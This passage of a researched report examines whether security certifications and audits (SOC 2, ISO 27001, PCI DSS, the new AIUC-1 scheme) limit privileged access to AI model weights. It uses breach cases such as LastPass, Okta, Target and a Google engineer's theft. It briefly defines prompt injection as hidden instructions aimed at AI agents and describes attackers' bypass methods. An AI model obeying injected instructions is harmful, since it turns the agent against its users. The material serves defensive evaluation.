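| Nobody approved a new engineer's access | Nonconformity, if the policy requires approval | Exception | Fails 7.2.3 |
| One promised quarterly review is missing | Usually a minor nonconformity | Exception | Can pass if the remaining reviews are no more than six months apart |
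| An engineer who left the company still has access | Nonconformity | Exception | Fails 8.2.5, on removing leavers' access immediately |
| Three engineers no longer need access, but every review confirmed it | Nonconformity, if the auditor questions the reviews | Exception, if the accountant questions the reviews | Fails 7.2.2, if the assessor compares access with jobs |
| 37 engineers need access for three hours a week and hold it permanently | None, if the company has accepted the risk | None | None under 7.2.2; 7.2.6 may stop them opening the files directly |

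### What a PCI DSS assessor has to examine

PCI DSS assessors have less choice about what to test, because they follow the standard's own test procedures. For 7.2.2, which requires access to be assigned by job and least privilege, the assessor must examine access settings, including those of privileged users, and interview the responsible managers. For 7.2.6, the assessor also checks the database or storage configuration to see whether ordinary staff can access the card data directly.

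PCI DSS assessors may use samples too. They have to explain how they chose each sample, and it has to represent the whole group, including the different types of system and user. The company can't apply a requirement to only a sample of its accounts.

An assessor who follows these procedures is more likely to catch the three engineers from the old project than an accountant who only checks that reviews took place, because the procedures include comparing access with jobs. The 37 would still pass, because their managers would explain that the engineers need the data, and 7.2.2 doesn't require anyone to establish how many hours a week they need it.

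### What an attempted theft would show

In a penetration test, people try to break into a company's systems with its permission. PCI DSS requires one at least every 12 months, from both inside and outside the network. SOC 2's points of focus list penetration testing as one way for a company to evaluate its controls. ISO 27001 doesn't explicitly require it.

To test the protection of the weights, the security team could put a worthless file the size of a model in the research storage, with the same permissions as the real weights. At three in the morning, a tester logs in as one of the 40 engineers and starts to copy it. If the connection can copy one terabyte in two hours and the security staff stop the transfer after 30 minutes, the tester has 250 gigabytes. If nobody reacts until the day shift arrives, the tester has the whole file.

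An auditor who reviews documents would learn that the company logs access and that somebody reviews the alerts. The decoy test would also show whether one stolen login is enough, whether anything limits how much data can leave, and how quickly people respond. The testers could then start from the account of an administrator who isn't among the 40 and see whether the administrator can add themselves to that group without anyone noticing.

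The same approach would work on temporary elevation. Over a month, the tester could send ten plausible but false requests from engineers' accounts and count how many the approvers grant. The company would then have its own figure for how often approvers check a request.

Such tests usually last a few weeks, follow agreed rules and rarely involve bribery, so a failed attempt is weak evidence that a foreign intelligence agency would also fail. Testers may not even report a successful copy as a security flaw, since they used a valid login with an access right that the company had granted deliberately. The company's managers would have to decide that the right itself was the problem.

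### Who pays the auditor, and who checks the auditor's work

Under all three frameworks, the company being audited normally pays for the audit. An auditor who is harder to satisfy than competitors may lose the client. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises payment by the client as a potential threat to impartiality. Its safeguards include requiring that the people who decide whether to issue a certificate are not those who did the audit, and barring a certification body from certifying a system on which it recently gave consultancy.

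Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain and ANAB in the United States, review certification bodies' past audit files and observe some audits. This can expose an auditor who skips steps, but it is unlikely to change the result for the 37 engineers, because an accreditation assessor checks only whether the auditor applied the standard competently.

The main check on accountants is peer review, usually every three years. According to the website SOC 2 Auditors, firms that do SOC 2 work need a System Review, which covers their quality control and a selection of their engagements. Plante Moran's *Why a high quality SOC examination report matters* (2026) refers readers to an AICPA database where they can look up a firm's peer review status and the date of its latest review.

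The AICPA now thinks peer reviewers often need to look at more than one SOC 2 file. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes a May 2026 alert on firms that depend heavily on outside compliance platforms. If timelines look unreasonable or reviewers see other warning signs, they may select about five engagements from different partners and compare the reports with each other and with the previous year's. Identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests suggest the firm didn't adapt its work to each client. The reviewer can then call the engagements "nonconforming", and the firm may have to revise its quality management or let an outsider review completed work. AICPA staff planned to contact review teams early in the process from 1 June 2026.

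Those platforms add to the pressure that the client's fee puts on the accountant. A vendor may refer many clients to one accounting firm, set the deadline for the examination or sell it in a package at a fixed price. The Journal of Accountancy's *SOC engagements* treats these as possible threats to independence, along with contracts that make the accountant pay the vendor for access to evidence. An accountant who can't reduce a significant threat to an acceptable level has to decline the work or stop. Promising a "100% pass rate" may also break the profession's advertising rules.

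KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* warns companies that their report loses credibility if their auditor lacks independence. KPMG and many of the accountants who criticise quick examinations compete with cheaper firms for this work. Their warnings are plausible, but they have an interest in persuading customers that good audits take time and money.

### The allegations against Delve

*Delve*, a March 2026 Substack post by the anonymous writer DeepDelver, accused the compliance start-up Delve of inventing evidence of board meetings, tests and procedures. It also alleged that Delve wrote auditors' conclusions for audit firms, which then signed them without doing the work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) notes that the allegations cover ISO 27001 as well as SOC 2.

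Much of the evidence comes from a leak. *The Delve Scandal*, a post on the blog of the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, describes a publicly accessible spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. Of the 494 SOC 2 reports analyzed, 493 allegedly contained the same text, including the grammatical errors, with only the company's name, logo and signature changed. The post adds that the drafts already contained the auditor's conclusions and test results before clients had supplied a description of their systems or any evidence.

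Delve disputes the allegations. It attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* reports that Delve's chief executive called the source a hacker, not a whistleblower.

The template explanation is reasonable for some of the text, since honest accountants reuse wording and two companies that review access every quarter may need nearly the same sentence. It is a much weaker explanation for identical test results or for conclusions that came before the evidence. But the leaked documents were drafts, and a draft with the results filled in doesn't prove that the accountant signed it unchanged. Settling that would require comparing the final reports with the accountants' working papers.

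Three AI start-ups that used Delve (Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x) announced that they were moving to rival platforms, Inc. reports. Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, cut ties with it. WeMoral mentions a class action. No regulator, court or state accountancy board appears to have published a finding by early December 2026. The AICPA has said it is looking into anonymous allegations against one compliance vendor, which seems to be Delve, but it hasn't announced a result.

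If the allegations are true, the affected reports provide no evidence about access. A report could describe quarterly reviews at a company that had never made a list of its administrators. IANS warns that companies that trusted flawed certificates may also face liability and regulatory exposure.

Better policing of auditors would deal with this kind of failure. It wouldn't make an honest auditor object to the 37 engineers.

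### What a reader can learn from a full report

Auditors reply that customers should read the report, not just ask whether one exists. Pawlicki of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that a SOC 2 examination gives the same level of assurance as an audit of financial statements, and that the report itself, with its information on the controls and the accountant's opinion, is what really matters. An accountant can be very sure that a quarterly review took place without judging whether quarterly is often enough, so the reader has to decide that.

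Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's working group on SOC 2, suggests asking whether the report fits the system, whether the controls match the industry's risks, and whether the tests suit the controls. The Journal of Accountancy also warns against reports that rely too much on inquiry, where the accountant takes the client's word. If the accountant tested the access review only by asking the director who does it, the reader has little evidence of how often the director has removed anyone's access.

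A customer worried about standing access to the weights could look for answers to these questions in a full SOC 2 report:

| Question | Where to look | What the reader may find |
|---|---|---|
| Is the research storage included? | Description of the system | Often only the production service |
| Does access expire? | Description of access controls | A time limit, if the company uses temporary elevation and chose to describe it |
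| Who approves access, and how often? | Controls listed under CC6.2 and CC6.3 | One approval on joining the team, or one for each use |
| Did the reviews take place? | Accountant's tests and results | How the accountant tested them, and any exceptions |
| How large was the sample? | Accountant's tests and results | Sometimes a number, mainly where there were exceptions |
| What happened after a failure? | Exceptions and management's response | The company's explanation, which the accountant may not have tested |
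| How many people have access? | Description of the system | Usually nothing |

If an audit report mentions only approval and quarterly review, and not when access expires, the access is probably permanent, because a company that had removed standing access would have good reason to describe the controls that replaced it. The reader can then ask the company how many accounts can open the weight files now, and how many more could gain that access within an hour.

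The auditors' reply is reasonable for a bank or hospital that has a security team and gives the company enough business to get its questions answered. It doesn't help people outside the company who might be harmed by a theft, since they normally can't see the report.

### The AICPA's AI assurance scheme

In October 2026 the AICPA announced a new scheme with the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed start-up. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents. *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) explains that the scheme combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, a set of controls for AI agents. It is still in pilot, and the Journal of Accountancy expects the full launch in early 2027.

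AIUC-1 dates from 2025 and has more than 50 controls. Zeltser, in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, says it covers risks that existing certifications leave out, such as prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in text that an AI agent will read. KPMG (2026) reports that one of its own AI products went through more than 900 technical tests for certification, including tests for hallucinations and prompt injection. These tests mainly examine how an AI system behaves, and a model can resist every prompt injection even if 40 engineers are able to copy it.

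Two of the AIUC-1 controls, as reproduced by LatticeFlow AI, concern access. Under B006, a company must set and enforce administrative privileges for AI systems "in accordance with access control policy". B007 calls for encryption, access controls and authorisation in the environment where a model is deployed. An auditor could use B007 to ask about the weights on the servers that handle customer requests. Neither control mentions weights, a maximum number of people or an expiry date, and under B006 the auditor would check privileges against the company's own policy. B007 doesn't clearly cover the research storage, because that isn't a deployment environment. Many companies that sell agents rent the underlying model from another firm and have no weights to protect.

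The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* comes closer to covering the research copy. It tells auditors to examine a model's whole life cycle, including training, and to ask whether the provider has controls on access to the model. A quarterly review of 40 people's access would count as such a control.

The trust services criteria may also change, as the AICPA has proposed updates and is taking comments until mid-January 2027, according to the Journal of Accountancy. KPMG expects the changes to streamline the criteria and cover technologies such as AI. If a revised criterion required privileged access to expire, accountants would have to treat the 37 permanent grants as a design flaw in the company's controls, which they could find by reading the access policy, without drawing a sample.

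## Whether certified organisations have controlled administrator access

Several organisations have lost data through powerful accounts or keys while certified or soon after passing an assessment. The table lists four of them, along with xAI, whose status at the time is unclear.

| Case | Certificate or assessment | Was the failed system in scope? | Right that somebody misused | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
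| LastPass, 2022 | ISO 27001, 2013 edition | Not public | A key to customer backups, held by four engineers | CIS 12.8, on separate computers for administrative work |
| Okta, 2023 | ISO 27001 and SOC 2 | Not public | A service account that could open customers' support files | SOC 2's guidance on reviewing service accounts |
| Target, 2013 | PCI DSS, about two months earlier | The cash registers were; the contractor's portal may not have been | A contractor's remote login | PCI DSS rules on remote access and separate networks |
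| Google, 2022–23 | ISO 27001, for selected production infrastructure | Not public | An engineer's access to confidential files | SOC 2's CC6.7, on moving information |
| xAI, 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | A developer's key to private models | SOC 2's CC6.2, on removing credentials |

### LastPass

LastPass sells a password manager that keeps each customer's passwords in an encrypted vault. LastPass (2022) announced its ISO 27001 certificate on 27 July 2022, about two weeks before attackers broke in. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later investigated, and its *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025) describes the attack almost day by day.

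LastPass kept backups of its customer database in Amazon's cloud. Downloading and reading them required an Amazon access key and a separate storage key. The company encrypted the storage key and kept it with its source code. The decryption key was in the work vaults of only four senior engineers.

On 11 August an alert showed that a developer's account was attempting commands it was not authorised to run. An attacker had taken over the developer's company laptop and copied 14 of about 200 code repositories. The copied code included the encrypted storage key. LastPass replaced its Amazon access keys between 16 and 18 August. It believed the storage key was safe because few people could decrypt it.

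One of those four people had an outdated version of Plex, a program for streaming films, on a home computer. On 12 August an attacker, possibly a different one, used a known flaw in Plex to install software that recorded the engineer's typing. The attacker got the engineer's master password from the recording, and got past multi-factor authentication with a stolen browser cookie that marked the device as trusted. The attacker was in the engineer's work vault on 19 August, the day after LastPass finished replacing the access keys, and took both missing keys from it. Over the next five weeks the attacker copied the backup. It contained the email addresses of 1.6 million British customers, and encrypted passwords and notes from 1.2 million vaults.

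By the usual measures, LastPass restricted this right tightly. Four people held it, a tenth as many as the 40 engineers in the running example and far fewer than the 20 people RAND's level 3 would allow to copy model weights. If all four needed the key for their work, a quarterly review would have left them on the list. An auditor applying ISO 27001's single sentence on privileged rights might well have found nothing wrong.

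The ICO instead objected to how the engineers used the right. LastPass let them open their work vaults on their own devices, and encouraged staff to link their work and personal vaults so that one master password opened both. The ICO concluded that requiring company devices would have made the theft much less likely but not impossible, since the developer in the earlier attack was using one. CIS safeguard 12.8, which is only in IG3, comes closest among the general frameworks to preventing the theft, because it moves administrative work to machines without internet access.

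Temporary elevation might have helped LastPass less than it seems, because ending an engineer's right to open a file after four hours doesn't disable a key that somebody has already copied. LastPass would have needed a service that decrypted the backup on request without revealing the key. With that service, an attacker who spent five weeks copying would have had to request access many times, and a colleague might have noticed.

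It's hard to tell exactly how the certificate bears on the case. The ICO cites control 8.1 of ISO 27001:2022, on staff devices, and says LastPass held a certificate for that edition during the three years it examined. But ISO didn't publish the edition until October 2022, and the company's announcement names the 2013 edition. The announcement doesn't give a scope, so outsiders can't tell whether the certificate covered the backups. The ICO also lists a SOC 2 Type 2 report among the documents LastPass "currently" holds, but that doesn't show that LastPass had one in August 2022.

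The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) did not count LastPass's certificate in its favour when it fined the company £1,228,283. British law allows the regulator to take approved certification schemes into account, but the ICO found that none was relevant. It also said customers were entitled to expect the company to meet the standards of the accreditations it advertised.

Amazon's monitoring software raised an alert on 15 October, 23 days after the copying ended. The alert went to a mailing list made up of one LastPass employee and staff of a sister company from which LastPass was separating. The LastPass security team heard about it 18 days later. An auditor who checked whether alerts existed and went to a mailing list would have found that they did.

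### Okta

Okta manages logins for other companies and has long advertised ISO 27001 certification and SOC 2 reports. In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (2023), Okta's security chief, David Bradbury, described how an intruder used a service account between 28 September and 17 October 2023 to open files that 134 customers had sent to its support staff. Some files contained session tokens, which let a browser stay logged in without a password, and the intruder used them to take over sessions at five customers.

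An Okta employee had signed in to a personal Google account on a company laptop, and the browser had saved the service account's password to that Google account. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely broken into the employee's Google account or a personal device. Using a company laptop would have reduced the risk at LastPass, but it was not enough at Okta because the password could be accessed from other devices.

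The support system presumably needed the service account, so the account would have passed a check of whether it was authorised. Since 2022, SOC 2's guidance has recommended reviewing what an account can do. Such a review might have led Okta to narrow the account's rights, but the account would probably have kept standing access to at least some customers' files.

Okta had the relevant logs but misread them for two weeks. 1Password, a customer, reported suspicious activity on 29 September. Okta's investigators looked for someone opening support cases, but the intruder had gone directly to a page that listed the files, which produced a different type of log entry. They identified the account the intruder had used on 16 October, after another customer gave them a suspicious IP address.

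The breach did not affect Okta's main login service. An audit of that service could have been accurate without covering the support system, which held files from customers that let an intruder into those customers' systems.

### Target

The American retailer Target passed a PCI DSS assessment in September 2013, according to its chief executive at the time. Between 27 November and 15 December, attackers took about 40 million card numbers from its cash registers.

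*A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by staff of the US Senate's commerce committee, traced the break-in to a login stolen from Fazio Mechanical, a refrigeration contractor. Fazio used the login for billing, contracts and project management, and did not need access to Target's cash registers. How the attackers got from that login to the registers has never become fully public.

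In 2013, PCI DSS's rules on remote access by outside firms protected the card systems, so an assessor could leave out Target's billing portal if it was properly separate from those systems. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in *Inside Target Corp., Days After 2013 Breach* (2015) on a confidential test that Verizon did for Target just after the theft. Verizon's consultants found nothing to stop them reaching the registers from elsewhere in the network, and within a week they had cracked 86% of the passwords they tested. If Krebs's account is right, it seems more likely that the September assessment missed a very large fault than that Target's network deteriorated so fast.

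An AI company that certifies only its production system depends on the same kind of separation. In the earlier example, eight engineers could read the production copy of the weights. That limit would offer little protection if anyone on the research network could get into the production storage.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a software engineer, joined Google in 2019. From May 2022 to April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential files from Google's network to his personal Google cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). He downloaded them to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned. The 2024 indictment alleged that he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDF files, which helped him avoid detection.

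The files described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large AI models. None of the charges appears to involve model weights.

In January 2026 a jury found Ding guilty on 14 counts, which the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented as theft for China's benefit. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that in August the judge threw out the seven economic espionage counts because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The seven convictions for stealing trade secrets stood.

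On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The judge also fined him $2,500 according to Miller (2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*), or $25,000 according to Business Today (2026). Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

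Ding apparently didn't need a stolen login or an administrator account. If his job required the files, reviewers would have confirmed his access every time, as they would for the 37 engineers who still work with the weights in the earlier example. He would have had to request temporary elevation, but over almost a year he could have copied a few pages during each approved session. SOC 2's CC6.7, which covers restricting the movement of information, is the closest control to the problem, but uploads from Google's network to Google's own cloud service may have looked much like normal work.

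A limit on output would have done little to stop Ding either. As plain text, 2,000 pages are about six megabytes, which RAND's example server with limited output could send in only 15 hours. Ding's case is therefore better evidence about the theft of designs and know-how than about the theft of weights, which are far larger.

There is no public record of whether Google's ISO 27001 certificate covered the systems that stored these files.

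### A leaked key at xAI

In 2025 a developer at xAI published a working key to the company's models on GitHub, a site for sharing code (Krebs, *xAI Dev Leaks API Key for Private SpaceX, Tesla LLMs*, 2025). GitGuardian, a firm that searches for leaked keys, warned the developer on 2 March. The key still worked on 30 April, 59 days later, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team.

Anyone who found the key could send questions to at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. As far as Krebs's report shows, the key didn't let them download the weights, so the loss was much smaller than if the models had been stolen.

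Temporary access would have worked well here, because a key that expired after eight hours would have been useless by the next day, even if nobody had read GitGuardian's warning. The CIS Controls' 45-day limit on dormant accounts might not have helped, because the developer's account was presumably in use. xAI now lists SOC 2 for its business plans, but that doesn't show what an accountant had examined by March 2025.

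### Gaps that remain under full compliance

Anyone can find a few certified companies that suffered a breach. Researchers have also examined the standards and the checks more systematically.

In *Compliance Cautions*, Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues (2020) asked what could still go wrong at an organisation that followed every written rule. They read three American standards, for federal tax information, payment cards and the electric grid, line by line and treated each as a literal checklist. They found 148 problems of varying severity. Experts at organisations that use the standards assessed 49 of these, confirmed that 36 existed in their own systems and thought another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere.

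The result supports the view that full compliance can leave serious gaps, even under fixed rules such as PCI DSS. But a good assessor reads a standard less literally than the researchers did, and the experts assessed only a third of the problems. The study also looked at weaknesses rather than breaches, so it can't show whether compliant companies are safer than non-compliant ones. PCI DSS has since moved to a new version.

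PCI DSS requires many online shops to have an approved service scan their websites for flaws. Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2019) tested these scans in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. They built a shop with 35 flaws that they could switch on and off, and had six scanners examine it. None fully followed the PCI scanning guidelines, and the researchers obtained certificates for a shop that still had major flaws. They then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites with their own tool and found that 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them.

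These numbers are worrying, but they concern faults that a scanner can find from outside, such as old software or weak encryption. An outside scan can't count the administrators or tell who still needs access. The study is good evidence that a commercial check can be much weaker than the standard behind it, but it doesn't show whether human assessors test privileged access properly.

### RAND's comparison of compliance regimes

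Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) make a broader comparison in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report. They say they studied seven American regimes, but their overview lists eight, including PCI DSS and the rules for nuclear plants, chemical facilities, health records and defence contractors. The regimes did not include ISO 27001 or SOC 2. The researchers also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, few of whom worked at AI labs at the time.

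Audits have found weak security at organisations that had assessed themselves. The US Defense Department originally let contractors vouch for their own security. In 2019, auditors examined a sample of these contractors and found some that lacked multi-factor authentication and protected sensitive information poorly. The department has since moved many contractors to independent assessments. Health regulators also found widespread failures once they began to audit organisations that had mostly assessed themselves.

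Independent checks also need enough staff. American health privacy rules cover more than a million organisations, and the office responsible for them at one point had 60 investigators, or about one for every 17,000. An annual audit of a handful of AI companies would be far easier to staff.

Mitch and colleagues found that a regime works less well when its leadership, requirements, checks or penalties are weak. They mostly judged how well a regime works by whether organisations comply. They could not determine which regime produces the best security, because too little data on breaches and other outcomes is public. The contractor audits show that independent assessors find failures that companies don't report, but the comparison does not establish whether the companies then suffer fewer thefts.

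### Do certified companies have fewer breaches?

No published study seems to have settled whether an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report predicts fewer breaches. Researchers studying ISO 27001 have tended to measure profits and productivity, which are easier to find in company accounts.

Comparing the number of breaches at certified and uncertified companies would be misleading, because certified companies often are larger, hold more valuable data and attract more attackers. Suppose certification halves the chance that a serious attack succeeds, from 2% to 1%. If certified companies face ten such attacks a year and others face one, about 10% of the certified companies will suffer a breach each year, compared with 2% of the others. Certification would look harmful despite halving the risk from each attack.

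Differences in detection and disclosure add to the distortion. A large company with customers in many countries usually has to disclose a breach and has the staff to notice one, while a small company without a certificate may never learn that somebody copied its files. The cases above are known in such detail partly because regulators, courts or angry customers demanded an explanation.

A company that can afford an audit can probably also afford a good security team, so it would have fewer successful attacks even if the audit achieved nothing. The British government reports that organisations with the controls of Cyber Essentials, a national scheme of basic technical rules, make 92% fewer claims on their cyber insurance. This is encouraging for fixed minimum rules, and the scheme includes rules on administrator accounts. But careful organisations are more likely to join, so the controls may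 explain only part of the difference.

Certificates can also attract less trustworthy companies. Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* that websites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. Companies that have trouble gaining trust in other ways benefit most from a seal, especially if it is easy to get. An ISO 27001 audit takes much more work than TRUSTe's checks did, so the effect is probably weaker for ISO 27001 certification.

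A better study would compare similar companies that face different requirements. For example, card brands generally require an outside PCI DSS assessment for merchants above a certain number of transactions and let many smaller ones assess themselves. Researchers could compare breaches among merchants just above and just below that threshold, who should otherwise be similar. They would need breach records that the card brands hold and mostly don't publish.

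### Were the breached companies really compliant?

Defenders of certification usually respond to cases such as Target's by arguing that the standard works and that companies are breached when they stop following it. In 2009 Ellen Richey, then head of risk at Visa, said that no breached company had yet been found to be compliant with PCI DSS at the time of its breach. Verizon, which investigates many card thefts, made the same claim in its *2015 PCI Compliance Report* about every breached company its team had examined in ten years.

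The reply is plausible, because Verizon also found that fewer than 29% of companies were still fully compliant less than a year after passing an assessment. A company that reviews access before the assessor's visit may not do so again until the next visit is due.

But if 71% of all companies have lapsed, most breached companies will have lapsed too, even if compliance offers no protection. In that case, the probability that none of ten breached companies was compliant would be 0.71 to the tenth power, or about 3%. Such a result would be fairly strong evidence for the defenders if investigators had examined breached and unbreached companies in the same way.

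An ordinary assessor works from samples and has limited time, while a forensic team may spend weeks at a breached company and knows where the thief got in. If such a team could find a violation at 95% of companies, breached or not, it would have about a 60% chance of finding one at all ten of a group of breached companies. Violations at all ten would then be better evidence of how hard the team had looked than of whether PCI DSS prevents theft.

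The claim is testable in principle. Assessors could examine preserved records from breached and unbreached companies, using the same procedure and without knowing which were which. But the claim becomes unfalsifiable if its defenders treat a breach as proof of a violation. That is tempting with PCI DSS because an investigator can nearly always find a violation among its hundreds of detailed requirements and its broad ones, such as least privilege. The problems that Stevens and colleagues confirmed count against the strongest form of the claim, because they remained even when an organisation followed the text exactly.

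ISO 27001's rule on privileged access is so general that it's hard to show that a breached company broke it. The ICO found that LastPass had violated data protection law and mentioned the ISO control on devices in passing, but it did not find that the company had failed to meet ISO 27001. There seems to be no public record that the certification body withdrew LastPass's certificate.

The defenders' reply also implies that a valid certificate may not show current compliance. If Target complied in September but had stopped complying by late November, its assessment was out of date within about ten weeks, yet a bank that checked in December would still have found it valid.
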